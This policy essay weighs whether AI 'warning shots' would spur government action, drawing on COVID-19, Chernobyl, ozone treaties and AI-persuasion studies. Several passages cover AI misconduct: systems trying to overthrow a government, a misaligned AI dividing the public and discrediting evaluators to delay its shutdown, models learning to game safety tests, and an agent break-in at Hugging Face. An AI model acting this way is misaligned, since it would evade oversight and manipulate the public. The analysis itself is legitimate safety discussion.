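By 2026 AI's effects were obvious and many Americans were worried, but they still disagreed about whether it could cause human extinction, much as Krakovna expected. The years of preparation Shah described also looked less certain. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects progress to become much faster within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He thinks a group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

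### Soares on warning shots

A warning shot is a limited disaster that shows a larger one is possible. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated COVID-19 as a test of whether a warning shot would make governments act sensibly. In early 2021 he urged people concerned about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares (2022) concluded that they had achieved "approximately nothing".

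His main example was gain-of-function research. He argued that banning it should have been fairly easy because few people wanted to do it and a pandemic had just killed millions. An AI ban would be much harder, since powerful commercial interests favored rushing ahead and the case for expecting a catastrophe was more abstract. He concluded that if governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research, they would not agree on an AI ban.

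Soares found it hard to understand the hope that AI might need only modest government action. He had some sympathy for the hope that sensible advisers might become more senior over time, but asked why they would be so much more influential in 2041 than in 2021.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, replied that COVID-19 was only one example and that governments sometimes fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. He therefore still saw perhaps a 10% chance that they would handle AI sensibly. Other readers suggested the bans on chemical weapons and on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, as successes. But one of them cited the researcher Anders Sandberg's rule that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had limited military value and manufacturers could replace CFCs, whereas companies and governments want advanced AI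 very much.

The limited spread of nuclear weapons fits Sandberg's rule less well, because many countries had reason to want them. However, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting them, and had the power to pressure smaller states.

Shah and another safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, objected that Soares was looking at the wrong institutions. They hoped a warning shot would change the behavior of AI companies, not governments. Two commenters who shared the same fears about AI made very different rough guesses about how much a warning shot would help. Thomas Larsen thought one was unlikely, but that if it occurred, there was an 80% chance that society would put more resources into safety, and then a 70% chance that this would be enough, which makes a 56% chance of both. The corresponding figures from the other commenter, elifland, imply a chance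 of less than 1% that a warning shot would turn a catastrophe into a good outcome.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a partial test. Dario Amodei cited the attack as one reason he wanted slower progress, according to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, reports that developers agreed in the September accord to let outside evaluators into their labs. The companies responded, as Hubinger and Shah had hoped, though the accord is voluntary. Congress was still negotiating over safety rules in December, which fits Soares's low expectations of governments.

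### What one failure can show

The failure to ban gain-of-function research is evidence about AI policy only to the extent that governments which handle one danger badly tend to handle others badly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments are good at acting on warnings. If good governments would fail to pass the ban 40% of the time and bad ones 90%, the failure should lower her estimate to about 31%. If the ban was so hard to pass that even good governments would fail 70% of the time, her estimate should drop only to about 44%.

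The ban did face an unusual difficulty, because nobody has established whether research caused the pandemic. Officials who think the virus came from animals have less reason to see it as a warning about laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that even a remote chance that such research had killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest work. That is a good argument for a ban, but governments may still act more readily when they agree on a cause.

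Since 2022, Trump has ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the United States was moving away from funding it, but they point to the lack of global coordination and say the issue may have become harder to solve because it is more politicized.

Other disasters have had quicker results. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, radioactive fallout crossed Europe, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it within two days. Within five months, governments agreed on two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had technical experts, experience in drafting treaties, and the Soviet Union as a member. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania did little harm abroad and led to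 no treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a nonbinding plan.

Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, but governments did not agree to limit them until 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. By then a United Nations agency had prepared the negotiations, and DuPont, a major producer, had alternatives it could sell.

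The ozone and Chernobyl agreements shared several advantages: the harm had a clear cause and crossed borders, an institution was ready to organize talks, and there was a practical solution. COVID-19 also crossed borders, but its cause was in dispute. AI has no established equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and companies have no equally profitable substitute for more advanced systems.

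People can agree on which AI system caused an incident and still disagree about what it means. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine* compares the Hugging Face incident to the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, and blames human error and hubris. It also notes that researchers had switched off many of the models' safeguards for the test. A reader could reasonably see the incident as a badly run experiment or as a sign that developers are losing control.

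The American government handled testing and closures badly, but through Operation Warp Speed it helped produce vaccines within a year. This counts against the claim that it is too incompetent to respond to a crisis. However, the program paid companies to make something they already wanted to sell, whereas restraining AI development would require companies to give something up. The program is therefore good evidence that governments can speed up useful technology, but only weak evidence that they can stop a profitable race.

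Governments can also respond to a warning by building the dangerous technology faster. One reader of Soares's post pointed out that Western governments listened when scientists warned that nuclear weapons were possible, and then hurried to build them. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) proposes a similar effort to build an automated AI researcher that could make ten years of progress in one.

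### Comparing the threats

The table compares the pandemic with a possible catastrophe from misaligned AI, which is AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

| Feature | COVID-19 | Misaligned AI | Cooperation against AI looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible deaths | More than 300,000 in the US by the end of 2020 | No mass deaths so far | Harder |
| Expert agreement | Broad on the danger, weaker on the measures | Weak on the size of the danger | Harder |
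| Who must act | Hundreds of millions of people | Mainly a few developers, chip suppliers and governments | Easier |
| Who profits from inaction | Businesses that closures would hurt | Some of the world's richest companies | Harder |
| Speed | Weeks from the first warnings to widespread infection | Years of warning so far, possibly little time later | Unclear |
| Shared task | Mostly total-effort, but best-shot for inventing vaccines | Depends on the measure | Unclear |

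The lack of deaths from AI may matter less than it seems. Americans saw COVID-19 deaths mount throughout 2020 and still divided over precautions. Visible deaths can prove that a danger exists, but people can still disagree about its size, its cause and what to do about it.

Experts disagree more about AI. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5% to 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the average was between 15% and 20%. Even a 5% risk would justify strong precautions in most fields, but a politician who opposes precautions can truthfully say that the typical researcher expects humanity to survive.

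Some of the companies that would lose money from a slowdown have asked for one, which complicates the question of who profits. Such an unexpected request could be persuasive, but smaller rivals suspect the leading companies' motives. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* quotes Aidan Gomez, founder of the smaller developer Cohere, asking whether a few dominant companies should set the world's safety standards. Amodei argues that the companies need an exemption from competition law because regulators could otherwise treat a joint slowdown as collusion.

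### When one careless developer is enough

Restraint on AI is a weakest-link task if a single dangerous system could cause a catastrophe that nobody else could stop. Every developer able to build such a system would then have to hold back, and the least careful one would determine the result. Suppose five developers can build it and each has a 95% chance of holding back, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold back is about 77%. With twenty developers, it falls to about 36%.

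Security is part of this task because a developer's restraint achieves little if someone steals its model. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that China is already stealing models from American companies.

Public cooperation matters less directly in countering an AI threat than it did in the pandemic. Someone who thinks AI is harmless cannot build an advanced system at home, so millions of people could reject the warnings without doing immediate damage. Partisan conflict becomes dangerous if it prevents a government from controlling a developer or keeping an agreement with another country.

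A few countries may also be able to restrain the rest. One reply to Soares noted that making advanced chips depends on companies in only a few countries. If every chip must pass through several stages of production, cutting off one stage would stop the supply, so controlling chips is closer to a best-shot task. But every major supplier at that stage has to cooperate. Chip controls would also become less effective if better software let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

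Other forms of restraint are total-effort tasks. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes cases in which people and money move from very large models to other projects. Each move slows progress a little, even if other developers continue. Preventing smaller accidents is also a total-effort task, since each company that tests its systems properly reduces the number of break-ins.

The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China pause advanced AI research together for a couple of years while safeguards catch up. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* welcomes the plan's promise of economic growth but says it reads a bit like a fairy tale. The plan needs support from far fewer people than a mask campaign does, but either government could make it fail by cheating or withdrawing.

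### A Warp Speed for AI safety

Several proposals would have the government speed up AI safety the way Operation Warp Speed sped up vaccines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* would bring the leading companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a federal center to fund research on controlling AI. It argues that this would also protect the AI industry from an accident as damaging to its future as Three Mile Island was to nuclear power.

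Warp Speed had a clear goal, because the FDA had said how well a vaccine needed to work. Researchers have no comparable test for whether an AI system is safe. Christiano says models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by learning to cheat more cleverly, so passing a test might show only that a model has learned how to pass it. Funding several safety methods at once, as Warp Speed did with vaccines, would help less if they all shared this flaw.

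Some narrower goals suit the approach better. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends speeding up technology for verifying that companies and countries are keeping AI agreements. Engineers could test such technology against attempts to cheat, and one good design could serve many countries. The paper also recommends speeding up technology that helps society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. Both would be useful even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong, which may make them easier for skeptics to support.

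In *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, Coller calls for a permanent Warp Speed that could quickly produce vaccines and drugs against a virus designed with AI. This proposal is closest to the original program, because scientists know how to test a vaccine. It would also have the same main weakness if nobody planned how to persuade people to get vaccinated.

### A threat that could choose its message

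A virus can benefit from division but cannot cause it on purpose, whereas a misaligned AI might. It could delay being shut down by keeping people divided over whether it was dangerous. A company, politician or foreign government that benefited from weak rules could also use an obedient AI system to keep people divided. Wei Dai, replying to Krakovna in 2020, predicted that AI risk would become politicized and that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to help block a response.

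Christiano includes politics and persuasion among the advantages AI systems could have in a takeover, alongside hacking and new weapons. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course a takeover attempt would. But the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to take full control. The attack is also not evidence that an AI system has tried to divide the public for its own ends.

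The pandemic exposed several weaknesses that a hostile AI system could exploit. Many people judged a precaution by which politicians supported it, so the system could try to make AI safety rules look like one party's project. After an accident, it could promote competing explanations. Even if none of them convinced people, doubt about the cause might be enough to delay a response, as with the origin of the virus.

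An AI could also try to discredit the evaluators and agencies that people would rely on to establish what had happened. The CDC's real mistakes gave hostile politicians something to cite, and AI evaluators have also begun to make mistakes. Hindustan Times reports that while testing a model, Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched the kind of attack that the government created it to help prevent.

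Blocking an agreement can be much easier than changing public opinion. If a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and has 61 supporters, persuading two of them to switch is enough to stop it. A campaign that had almost no effect on national opinion could still matter if it swayed a few deciding votes.

### How well AI persuades people

In experiments, AI systems already persuade strangers better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

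| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching included seeing what the AI would have said in their place. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Its replies normally averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54, and included many more factual claims. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were bad at telling when a partner had made things up.

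In the fourth study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and that remaining effect could be due to chance. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

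Real campaigns also have to get people's attention. Participants were paid, and the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. If a campaign persuaded one in 100 adults to have a similar conversation, and the effect faded to 1.9 points, average opinion among all adults would move by only 0.019 points on the 100-point scale. Difficulty getting attention also limited most of the covert foreign campaigns during the pandemic.

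*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But it also found that traditional campaigns were much easier to expand, and concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared newer models with ordinary campaign advertisements and concluded that AI could be a powerful alternative to them. Tests using advertisements and paid conversations don't show what would happen if people talked to the same AI for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations preserve or increase the effect.

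These experiments also tested whether AI could persuade people to adopt a position, not whether it could make two groups dislike each other. The same persuasive skill could reduce some divisions. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Those humans were strangers, and an AI might not match the influence of someone's own doctor or a politician they already trust.

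Hundreds of millions of people use popular chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics, whereas a secret network of AI accounts would still have to find an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind the most persuasive systems could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A misaligned model in a popular chatbot could influence as many people without its developer's knowledge.
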